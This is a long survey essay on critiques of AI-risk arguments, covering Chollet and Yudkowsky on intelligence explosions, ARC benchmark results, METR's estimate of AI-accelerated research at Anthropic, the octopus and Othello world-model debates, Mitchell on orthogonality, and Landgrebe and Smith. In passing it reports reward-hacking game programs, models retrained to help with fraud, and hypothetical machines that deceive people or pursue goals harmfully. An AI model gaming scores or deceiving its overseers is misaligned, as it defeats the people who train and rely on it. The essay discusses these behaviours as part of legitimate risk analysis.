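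Yudkowsky answered Chollet's point about children raised without human company by arguing that nearly all children grow up among people, so there was no selection pressure for brains that develop without them. He thought such children were therefore little evidence of what engineers could design. He pointed to AlphaGo, a program that learned from a large collection of human games of Go. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself.

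Go is an unusually favourable example, though. Its rules never change, and a program can play millions of games in a few days, each with a clear winner. Nobody can run a drug trial or an election that way. Mathematics is closer to Go because a computer can check a finished proof, and AI has since become very good at mathematics. AI research is somewhere in between, because engineers can measure whether a new model predicts text better than the old one, but they may first have to spend weeks training it.

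Chollet's argument about geniuses is weaker than it looks, because people differ so little from one another. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky asked why the same reasoning wouldn't show that humans can't build rockets, since even the smartest chimpanzees have failed to build them. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the most intelligent human as the limit of intelligence.

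However, the chimpanzee comparison also helps Chollet. People 50,000 years ago had brains much like ours, and they did not build rockets either. As Chollet said, the difference between them and us is mostly accumulated knowledge. Better brains therefore can't explain all of the difference in power between people and chimpanzees, though Yudkowsky tends to write as if they did.

The reply doesn't refute this point about culture, but the need for culture may not slow down a machine very much. Chollet wrote that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". A language model, however, learns from human culture during training. Yudkowsky asked in 2017 why an AI couldn't "eat the Internet", and companies have since trained their models on as much of it as they can. The harder question is whether an AI can add to knowledge much faster than civilisation does.

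Yudkowsky thought it could, partly because groups of people combine their abilities badly. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four strong players. But he had grown up studying other people's games, so even in this example he had a good deal of help from civilisation.

### Bottlenecks

Chollet wrote that no complex system in the real world keeps growing by a constant factor. Yudkowsky answered with world GDP, which has grown roughly that way for a long time, as people found ways around one shortage after another. His example refutes the claim as stated, but it doesn't show that growth can be sudden. An economy growing by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, and that growth takes the work of a whole civilisation.

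A more relevant question is how much faster AI research would go if researchers thought faster. Yudkowsky imagined speeding them up a thousandfold and guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for their experiments. He thought that giving ordinary researchers computers a thousand times faster might speed up progress by no more than a factor of five.

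Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, with eight weeks of thinking and programming and two weeks of waiting for a model to train. If an AI does all the thinking and programming instantly, the project takes two weeks. Research is five times as fast, but making the AI even quicker won't help until somebody shortens the training. A more intelligent AI might do that by designing smaller experiments or needing fewer of them, which is what Yudkowsky meant when he said that smart agents try to get around bottlenecks.

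Bottlenecks limit how fast an intelligence explosion could be, but the limit may be high. Yudkowsky uses the term "harmless supernova fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that anything with a limit must be safe, as if a fireproof suit could protect someone from a supernova because its heat is finite.

Chollet's argument about diminishing returns is stronger. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science has not been speeding up recently, and blamed bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot", but he gave no evidence that bureaucracy is the main cause. If discoveries get harder because researchers have already made the easy ones, machines will have the same problem. This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion would be fast, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible, which the essay's title implied it would.

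Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, expected to dislike the essay but agreed with parts of it, though not with its title. He accepted that intelligence alone seldom gives anyone much influence, and mentioned William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose later life was rather sad. But he thought science was accelerating, because scientists keep using their results to build better tools. He added that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it was large and fast enough.

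Barak rejected the idea of a lone genius machine but still thought there was a real chance that people would create a technology that destroys them. He wanted research on verifying that computer systems stay within set limits, and saw no benefit in thinking of them as a new species.

Most people who worried about AI risk set Chollet's essay aside. His next project had far more influence, mainly among AI researchers.

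### Intelligence as efficient learning

In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), Chollet argued that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing. A program's skill at chess shows little about its intelligence, because its makers can buy as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or extra practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out much of his mathematics, for each task it is roughly:

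difficulty of generalising to the new task / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills, averaged over many tasks. If two programs reach the same standard at chess, one after ten million games and the other after ten thousand, the second is more intelligent, provided it didn't start with a book of openings. The Decoder reports that he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. The definition still reflects his 2017 essay, since it applies to a particular range of tasks rather than to intelligence in general.

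To apply it, Chollet devised a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle has a few examples, each a pair of coloured grids from before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

An ARC-style puzzle might give two examples, each with a "before" and an "after" grid. In the first, a small red square starts on the left of a black grid with a grey bar down the right-hand edge, and it moves right until it touches the bar. In the second, the bar is along the bottom and a blue cross drops onto it. The test grid has a green L near the bottom and a grey bar along the top. Most people would move the L straight up until it touches the bar, although they have never seen this puzzle before and nobody has told them the rule.

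The later ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules. For example, shapes with a hole in them might move towards the bar while solid ones move away. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people new to the game.

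### How the scores rose

The results below include figures collected by IntuitionLabs. They are not all comparable, because competition entries had to run offline and some companies' models used a great deal of computing power.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
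| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with an adapter |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
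| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with an adapter |

When ARC-AGI-3 was new, Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that AI models did badly on it because they relied on memorisation and its games were unlike anything they had seen, so "they're lost". A few months later, however, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down in a shorthand of its own, and used those notes to plan, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

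The adapter in the table is software that lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Without it, the model has only the notes it chose to write down. OpenAI had found in July that this setting and one that condenses long conversations together tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Zeng and colleagues went further with software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. On the public games, Sol scored 13% without this software and 95% with it.

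Chollet can claim this as support for his essay, because the same model did much better when the software around it improved. But he had expected a mind's surroundings to slow progress, and here engineers improved them within months without retraining the model. An AI that programs well could improve such software too.

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't prove that a system learns as efficiently as a person in the sense Chollet defined in 2019, because the benchmark counts actions in the game but not what the model learned beforehand. A large language model has read more than anyone could in a thousand lifetimes. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that the reasoning of current models is still limited by what their training covered. Even if they are right, somebody worried about AI risk wants to know what a machine can do and will find little reassurance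 in how much training it needed.

ARC is the part of Chollet's critique that AI researchers adopted. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams entered that year's two competitions, and big companies also test their models on ARC. The foundation that runs it is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing ideas instead of applying known ones. Each version targets what current models do badly, so a low score at launch is weaker evidence about the distance to human-level AI than it seems.

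Chollet has become more optimistic about timing. In 2017 he wrote that civilisation would develop superhuman AI over centuries. According to a machine-generated summary of a more recent interview, on the site Summify, he predicts that artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as 2030, and his company, Ndea, aims to build AI that improves itself without human involvement. If the summary is right, he is now trying to build the kind of self-improving system that he once said would not cause an intelligence explosion. This is consistent with the essay, in which he never denied that such systems could exist, but he evidently expects more from them than he used to.

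### Faster research and an explosion

For years neither side had much direct evidence about what happens when AI helps to build AI. That changed in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of the company's employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

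The estimate relies on an index that combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On the main estimate, that would mean AI was adding about 70% to the old pace of progress.

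These numbers are rough, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The difficulty Bales and colleagues raised about multiplying amounts of intelligence also applies, since a score that rises twice as fast means that ability is growing twice as fast only if every point on the index represents an equal gain. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

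If this is right, AI progress at Anthropic has not been linear, and Chollet's picture of a steady rate is wrong for at least one important case. But a doubled pace is not an explosion. If a lab cuts the time for each advance from a year to six months and stays at that pace, it will make ten advances in five years instead of five. In an explosion, each advance would shorten the time to the next, from six months to three and then to six weeks, until the lab hit some physical limit within about a year. METR's figures show that the pace has increased, but not whether it will keep increasing.

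Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, distinguishes handing a task to an AI, automating the task, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion, and warns that none of these guarantees the next. He cites ordinary software development as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, and he sees only a moderate increase in how quickly they release products. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, and people to keep the hard-to-specify work between those tasks.

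This is Chollet's bottleneck argument, with people as the bottleneck. It is a plausible forecast for the near future, but it relies on AI staying bad at the unspecified work, and Narayanan accepts that some of AI's current weaknesses at research may soon disappear. He also thinks the bottleneck is useful because it keeps people in control, and suggests that regulators should pay particular attention to any attempt to remove it.

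Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. At Anthropic it is a large company with expensive computers and many researchers who use AI, not a single program rewriting itself, even though Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. That is much closer to Chollet's civilisation improving its tools than to the "seed AI" Yudkowsky had in mind when he coined the term in 1998. It is closer still to what Barak expected, since the tools are speeding up progress.

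The arrangement could change if the AI took over more of the researchers' work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

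## Language models and the dispute over understanding

Language models are speeding up Anthropic's research, and some linguists and computer scientists deny that these models understand anything they read or write. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment about an octopus. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell shares many of their doubts and has also attacked the orthogonality thesis, which most critics of machine intelligence do not challenge.

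### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, asked what a system could learn about language if it only ever predicted text. They separated form from meaning. Form is anything one can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, namely what the speaker is trying to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intentions they can convey. One pair in M might link "Open the window!" to a wish for fresh air from a particular window. Understanding an expression means working out the right intention from it. Text contains only the first half of each pair, so Bender and Koller concluded that no amount of text could teach a system the relation.

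In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that and A is satisfied. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus can't offer anything useful.

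Searle assumed that the man in the Chinese Room could answer perfectly. Bender and Koller, by contrast, predicted that a system trained only on linguistic form would fail a sensitive enough test, because people keep saying new things about a changing world and nobody can memorise a reply to all of them.

Bender and Koller added two stricter cases. In one, a model is trained on all the Java programs on a code-sharing site, but never sees one run, and must then predict a program's output. In the other, it is trained on English text and photographs, with nothing to connect them, and must then count the jumping dogs in a picture. Bender and Koller agreed that these tests were unfair, but thought the unfairness showed what was missing from the training. They argued that children don't learn language from form alone either, since Dutch-speaking children who watch German television do not pick up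 German from it.

### The parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, used this argument in a wider case against building ever larger models. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings together bits of language according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning". They also wrote that its text is not grounded in "any model of the world", which is a claim about what is inside the machine.

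"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that researchers were wasting years on models that could pass tests of understanding without understanding anything. It also warns that readers can't help imagining a person behind fluent text. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. Extremists could use models to fill a recruitment forum with posts from imaginary sympathisers. Models also repeat the racism and sexism of the web, can leak personal details from their training data and use a lot of energy. Often nobody is accountable for whether their output is true.

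Most of these harms could occur even if the octopus argument were wrong. For example, a model that understood every word of a racist web page could still repeat it.

### What the argument proves and what it predicts

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that if meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, a system that has only language can't have it. The paper adds that the octopus test has the same weaknesses as Turing's. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to treating "understanding" as one thing, because text is enough for knowing how words and ideas fit together but not for knowing how to swing a hammer.

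The definition also leaves room for inference, as when a detective works out what happened in a room they never entered from the traces left there. Bender and Koller accepted that text carries a "reflection" of what people mean. It would take experiments to find out how much a good enough statistical model could recover about the world from that reflection.

Bender and Koller tested their predictions on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. One of its suggestions for a person facing a bear with only some sticks was to hold the sticks overhead until their heart stopped.

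| Task | What Bender and Koller expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Completing "Three plus five equals" | Beyond GPT-2 and, they argued, any pure language model | GPT-3, which OpenAI described the same year, could add two-digit numbers |
| Advising someone who has sticks and a bear | No useful reply | Any current chatbot gives sensible advice |
| Saying what a Java program will output | Impossible for a model that has seen only code | Current models often can, but their training included more than code |
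| Answering questions about a photograph | Impossible without some link between words and pictures | Current models usually can, with the perceptual errors Brooks would expect, but they trained on pictures with text |

A defender can fairly say that today's models differ from the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment. Companies train them on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code, and Bender and Koller said that a system might learn some meaning from such data. The last two rows therefore don't refute them.

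The first row does, because GPT-3 learned only by predicting text. One could reply that the web is full of sums with their answers, which provide a kind of grounding. Bender and Koller conceded something similar about Java, since shared code often includes tests that list inputs and expected outputs. But if sums and software tests count as more than form, then so does much ordinary writing, and hardly any real model learns from form alone.

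The bear example is less clear. The octopus had overheard only two people's conversations, while a chatbot has read what hikers and park rangers wrote about bears. But Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text was irrelevant, so the chatbot's success still counts against their argument.

### A game board inside a network

The claim that language models have no model of the world is easier to test in a very small world, such as the game of Othello. A player places a disc on an eight-by-eight board to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The list of moves shows where discs were placed but not their current colours, so working out which discs are black after twenty moves requires keeping track of all the flips.

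Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each game was a string of symbols, and each symbol stood for a move to one of the 60 squares where a player can move. The network was given neither the rules nor any description of the board. Before training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time, and afterwards 0.01% of the time. It could not simply have memorised the games, because a network trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

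They then trained a "probe", a small program, to guess the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc, on square E6 for example, as black instead of white. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that it used the record of the board to choose its moves.

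The first probes that worked were fairly complicated, and simpler ones, which can only add up weighted numbers, got at least a fifth of the squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The network labels discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and simple probes can read those labels well. This is close to what Agre called deictic representation, although nobody designed it into the network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with several other language models and found that they also learned the layout of the board.

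Othello is a toy problem, but related evidence comes from full-sized models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's Claude models names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an intermediate step that stood for Texas, and when they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence on the octopus thought experiment. A language model stores each word as a point in a high-dimensional space, with related words close together. A vision model does the same with pictures. A simple linear transformation, such as rotating and stretching one space, can closely align the two, even though one model has seen only text and the other only images. This suggests that both models have captured some of the same structure.

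If words and pictures have nearly the same arrangement, a clever enough learner might work out which words go with the unlabelled photographs. Bender and Koller had noticed the same possibility in translation. They wrote that if programs learned to translate well from separate piles of text in two languages, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless good translation doesn't require understanding. But researchers usually use some matched words and pictures to work out how the two arrangements line up, and the octopus has no matched examples.

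### What a critic can still say

The Othello experiment refutes the general claim that a system trained to predict sequences can't form a model of whatever produced them. A critic can still point out that a list of moves completely determines the state of the Othello board, whereas text never determines the state of the world. Text also contains lies, fiction and mistakes.

The critic can also doubt that the internal model is a good one. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes through New York. It nearly always gave valid directions, but its answers implied a street map containing roads that could not exist, and it handled detours badly. The network trained on Othello may have a similar flaw. In a 2025 essay on language models and world models, Mitchell took seriously the suggestion that it had learned many separate rules of thumb instead of a single coherent model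 of the game.

Whether a language model relies on rules of thumb matters for the risk argument, because a system that does should fail in unfamiliar situations. But people navigate cities with mental maps that are wrong in places, so a flawed model of the world can still support a good deal of competence.

The octopus still couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit. If understanding the word "coconut" requires that ability, a model trained only on text doesn't understand it. The evidence above doesn't contradict this version of the claim, but it implies little about what such a model might do.

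### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell (2021), of the Santa Fe Institute, wrote *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* after a run of failed promises, such as several car companies' claims that self-driving cars would be on sale by 2020. Mitchell blamed such overconfidence on four mistakes.

The first mistake is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus, borrowing from Bar-Hillel, had called this the first-step fallacy. People described Deep Blue as such a step, but it advanced computer chess rather than general intelligence. The objection is harder to apply to current language models, since a single model can translate, write software and do mathematics.

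The second is to assume that what people find easy is easy for machines. Mitchell relied on Moravec's paradox, and her examples of what machines find hard were making sense of a scene, walking down a crowded pavement and holding a conversation. The conversation example has held up much less well than the other two.

Mitchell's third fallacy concerns the names researchers give to programs and tests. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked programmers who called part of a program "UNDERSTAND", and told them to call it "G0034" and see whether anybody still believed that it understood. Mitchell applied this to benchmarks, since a machine that beats people at "reading comprehension" may have found a statistical shortcut. Bender and Koller had described such a case. The language model BERT did very well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but scored no better than chance once researchers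 added negated versions of the questions. McDermott's advice applies equally to critics, because the term "stochastic parrot" also assumes a conclusion that should be shown by experiment.

The fourth fallacy Mitchell described is to think that intelligence is all in the brain. She cited research suggesting that even abstract thought builds on the body, and complained that AI researchers mostly ignored it. Most of this research is about people, though, so it can't show that machines have to work in the same way.

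### Can intelligence and goals come apart?

Mitchell drew her objection to orthogonality from the fourth fallacy. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its old level and decides the best way is to get rid of people. Mitchell answered that this supposedly brilliant machine has no common sense. In people, she wrote, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires, a sense of self and an understanding of everyday life, and nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that "pure rationality" can exist without them. In her 2022 Quanta Magazine column, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, she added that nobody could simply insert goals into a generally intelligent machine. Its goals would have to develop as ours do, through a social and cultural upbringing.

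Part of the disagreement is about what "superintelligent" means. In a podcast debate with Russell, Mitchell said that a machine that used up all the energy in the universe on some simple errand would not deserve the word. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a LessWrong post, suggests that Russell meant the power to steer the future towards a goal, and that Mitchell meant something closer to friendly good sense. It proposes dropping the word and asking whether a machine with that power but without the good sense would be dangerous, a possibility that Mitchell's definition does not rule out.

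She also holds that a very capable machine would know what we meant. Current models support this claim, since they seldom take instructions absurdly literally, and Russell's example is now less convincing as a story about misunderstanding. But a machine could know what someone wants without caring about it, as a con artist does. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them.

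Her claim that goals and abilities develop together is harder to answer. The philosopher Peter Railton has similarly suggested that learning to notice what matters morally may be bound up with learning to notice what matters in general, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* and Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defend orthogonality as a claim only about which machines are possible. Facts about human psychology can't refute a claim that modest. But if the thesis is only about possibility, it doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely, and Mitchell was mostly talking about what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes risk writers for shifting from possibility to likelihood, and adds that the name contributes to the confusion because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

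Dung gives a better reply, arguing that to undermine orthogonality, a critic has to show that some abilities can be had or learned only by a system with particular goals. Experience with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score, suggests otherwise. Engineers can choose nearly any score, and the system gets good at raising it. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles forever, which takes skill but achieves nothing their designers wanted. Dung admits that nobody knows whether training on just any score could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

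Language models provide some evidence for both sides. They learn their abilities and their behavior from the same human writing, which is somewhat like the cultural upbringing Mitchell described. But people can retrain a finished model to insult its users or help with fraud, using a tiny fraction of the original training, and the model keeps most of its skills. It is less clear whether this retraining changes the model's final goals or only its behavior.

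The replies show that Mitchell's argument does not prove that a capable machine must have decent goals. They do not establish how often capable machines will have bad goals. If she is right that nobody can insert goals into a machine, there is still reason to worry. Developers would have to bring the machine up and hope it developed decent goals, and many humans have grown up to be tyrants.

### The Munk Debate

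On 22 June 2023 in Toronto, Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, debated Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. A week earlier, Taylor (2023) had reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that LeCun called the idea "preposterously ridiculous". The summary below follows *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a LessWrong post that openly favours Bengio and Tegmark.

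| Speaker | Side | Main position |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | For | Superhuman AI could be 5 to 20 years away, and people must admit the danger in order to prepare |
| Tegmark | For | The chance of catastrophe is above 10%, and nobody can just assume that such AI will be safe |
| LeCun | Against | Superhuman AI is coming, but people will build it to be docile, and the risk is about as small as that from an asteroid |
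| Mitchell | Against | AI will stay below the human level for a long time, and talk of extinction distracts from present harms |

LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side for incompatible reasons. If nobody can insert goals into an intelligent machine, as Mitchell thinks, then nobody can insert docility either, and LeCun's reassurance that machines can be made docile fails. Bridge collapses are rare because engineers worry about them, and LeCun's position likewise requires somebody to take the danger of AI seriously.

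Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked for votes by email. An early report put support at 61%, but the official figure was 64%, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point win for LeCun and Mitchell. The organisers announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the totals don't show that, because 13% could have moved one way and 10% the other. Because an unknown number of people voted by email, the three-point change may mean nothing.

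Mitchell's forecast now looks poor for intellectual work, since AI systems have settled famous problems in mathematics over the past year. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post, LeCun predicted that language models would soon be obsolete, but this hasn't happened.

### Present harms and future catastrophes

In her 2022 column Mitchell wrote of "something of an AI culture war". People who studied bias, privacy and job losses had little contact with people who studied extinction risk, and each group thought the other was working on the less urgent problem. Timnit Gebru had already lost a senior post at Google in a dispute over publishing the paper on stochastic parrots, on which she was a lead author.

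Relations got worse in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter cited the parrots paper as evidence of the dangers of AI. The paper's authors objected that the letter spread the hype they had warned about by treating the machines as powerful minds, and that it ignored the companies already doing harm.

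Critics on this side say that stories about superintelligence make AI products sound impressive and draw attention away from people AI is hurting now. Mitchell remarked that the alignment community looks to outsiders like a religion, with revered leaders and an all-powerful enemy. Risk researchers reply that the complaint about distraction assumes what it should prove, because if AI has a one in ten chance of killing everybody, paying attention to that is not a distraction. Commenters on the LessWrong post answered the charge that AI risk is science fiction by recalling that nuclear weapons were science fiction in the 1930s.

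The risk researchers are right about the logic, but money and attention are limited, so the critics might still be right that discussing existential risk draws both away from immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured public concern and don't show how funders or governments divide their budgets.

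The two groups share some concerns despite their quarrels. Mitchell quotes Scott Aaronson's distinction between "Orthodox" risk researchers, who fear machines that deceive us, and "Reform" ones, who worry at least as much about bad people using powerful machines. Bender and colleagues' example of a forum full of imaginary extremists is a small-scale version of the Reform worry. Like Bostrom's worry, neither of these depends on a machine that understands what it says.

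Bender remains as critical as before, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and paradise as two forms of the same hype. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 because he still thinks language models are a dead end, and started a company that builds systems meant to learn how the physical world works, largely from video. Mitchell has focused more on improving experiments than on joining either camp. She argues that researchers should test AI systems as psychologists test babies and animals, with controls that rule out shortcuts to the right answer.

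## Recent attempts to prove human-level AI impossible

Melanie Mitchell wants researchers to settle disputes about AI with better experiments, but some other critics think mathematics has already settled whether human-level AI is possible. Jobst Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible because nobody can write down an adequate mathematical model of a human brain. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues say they have proved that no machine can learn to behave like a person from examples in any realistic amount of time.

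### What Landgrebe and Smith mean by "complex"

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, give an argument with three main steps:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough to run it on a computer.
3. So no computer can have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows only if a computer would have to emulate a brain, or something very like one, to be as intelligent as a person. They believe the brain is entirely physical, and unlike Lucas and Penrose, they do not rely on Gödel's theorem.

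Landgrebe and Smith use the term "logic system" for anything whose behaviour can be predicted with equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it is working normally, but in their view it becomes a complex system if it gets out of control. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven properties that they associate with complex systems, all of which can be seen in a school playground.

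| Property | Meaning | In the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts and boundaries come and go | Children arrive, leave and invent new games |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part have different effects | A teacher's shout works differently from a toddler's |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once | Gravity pulls a child down the slide while friction slows them |
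| Non-ergodic | Averages don't predict an individual's path | The average break time says little about one child's year |
| Driven | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | The children have had breakfast |
| Context-dependent | The border with the surroundings keeps shifting | A dog outside the fence becomes part of the game |
| Chaotic | Tiny differences can grow | A ball lands an inch to the left and starts a feud |

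Nobody disputes that such properties make prediction harder. Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim that we will never have good enough models of these systems, however fast computers become.

### A gamble that ruins the average player

A process is ergodic if following one individual for a long time gives the same average as looking at many individuals at once. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will get about the same average score as 6,000 people who each roll a die once.

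Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the expected gain is 5% a round, but a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original money. Suppose four people start with $100 each and play two rounds, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of wins and losses. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, although three of the four have lost money. In a long game, nearly everyone loses almost all their money, while a few people become very rich.

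Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A training procedure adjusts a model f to reduce its average error on n examples:

average error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f(x) is the model's answer, y is the right answer and ℓ measures how bad the mistake is. A low average error reliably predicts future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Human life keeps producing new kinds of situation, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no set of examples can be adequate.

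This argument conflates non-ergodicity with a changing distribution. The odds in the gamble never change, so a program can learn nearly everything there is to know about the next round from a few hundred earlier ones. It can also calculate that most players will lose their money. Landgrebe and Smith say that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, but then their conclusion must depend on something besides non-ergodicity. The changing distribution is a better candidate, but it removes the guarantee of good performance without making failure certain. Someone who learned to drive in one city can usually drive in another, even without a mathematical guarantee.

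The book also describes the systems behind intelligence as non-Markovian, meaning that their behaviour depends partly on the distant past, as Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) explains. Snakes and ladders is Markovian, because a player's next square depends only on the dice and the present square. A conversation is non-Markovian, since "Not again!" may refer to something that happened years ago. A program that looked only at the present moment would fail here, but a language model takes in the earlier parts of a conversation, and engineers can give it records of previous ones. The limit on how much it can use is a practical one, and has been rising.

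### Does a machine have to model a brain?

Modelling a brain is hard. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 nerve cells. Scientists have mapped all the connections between them but still can't model the worm's behaviour.

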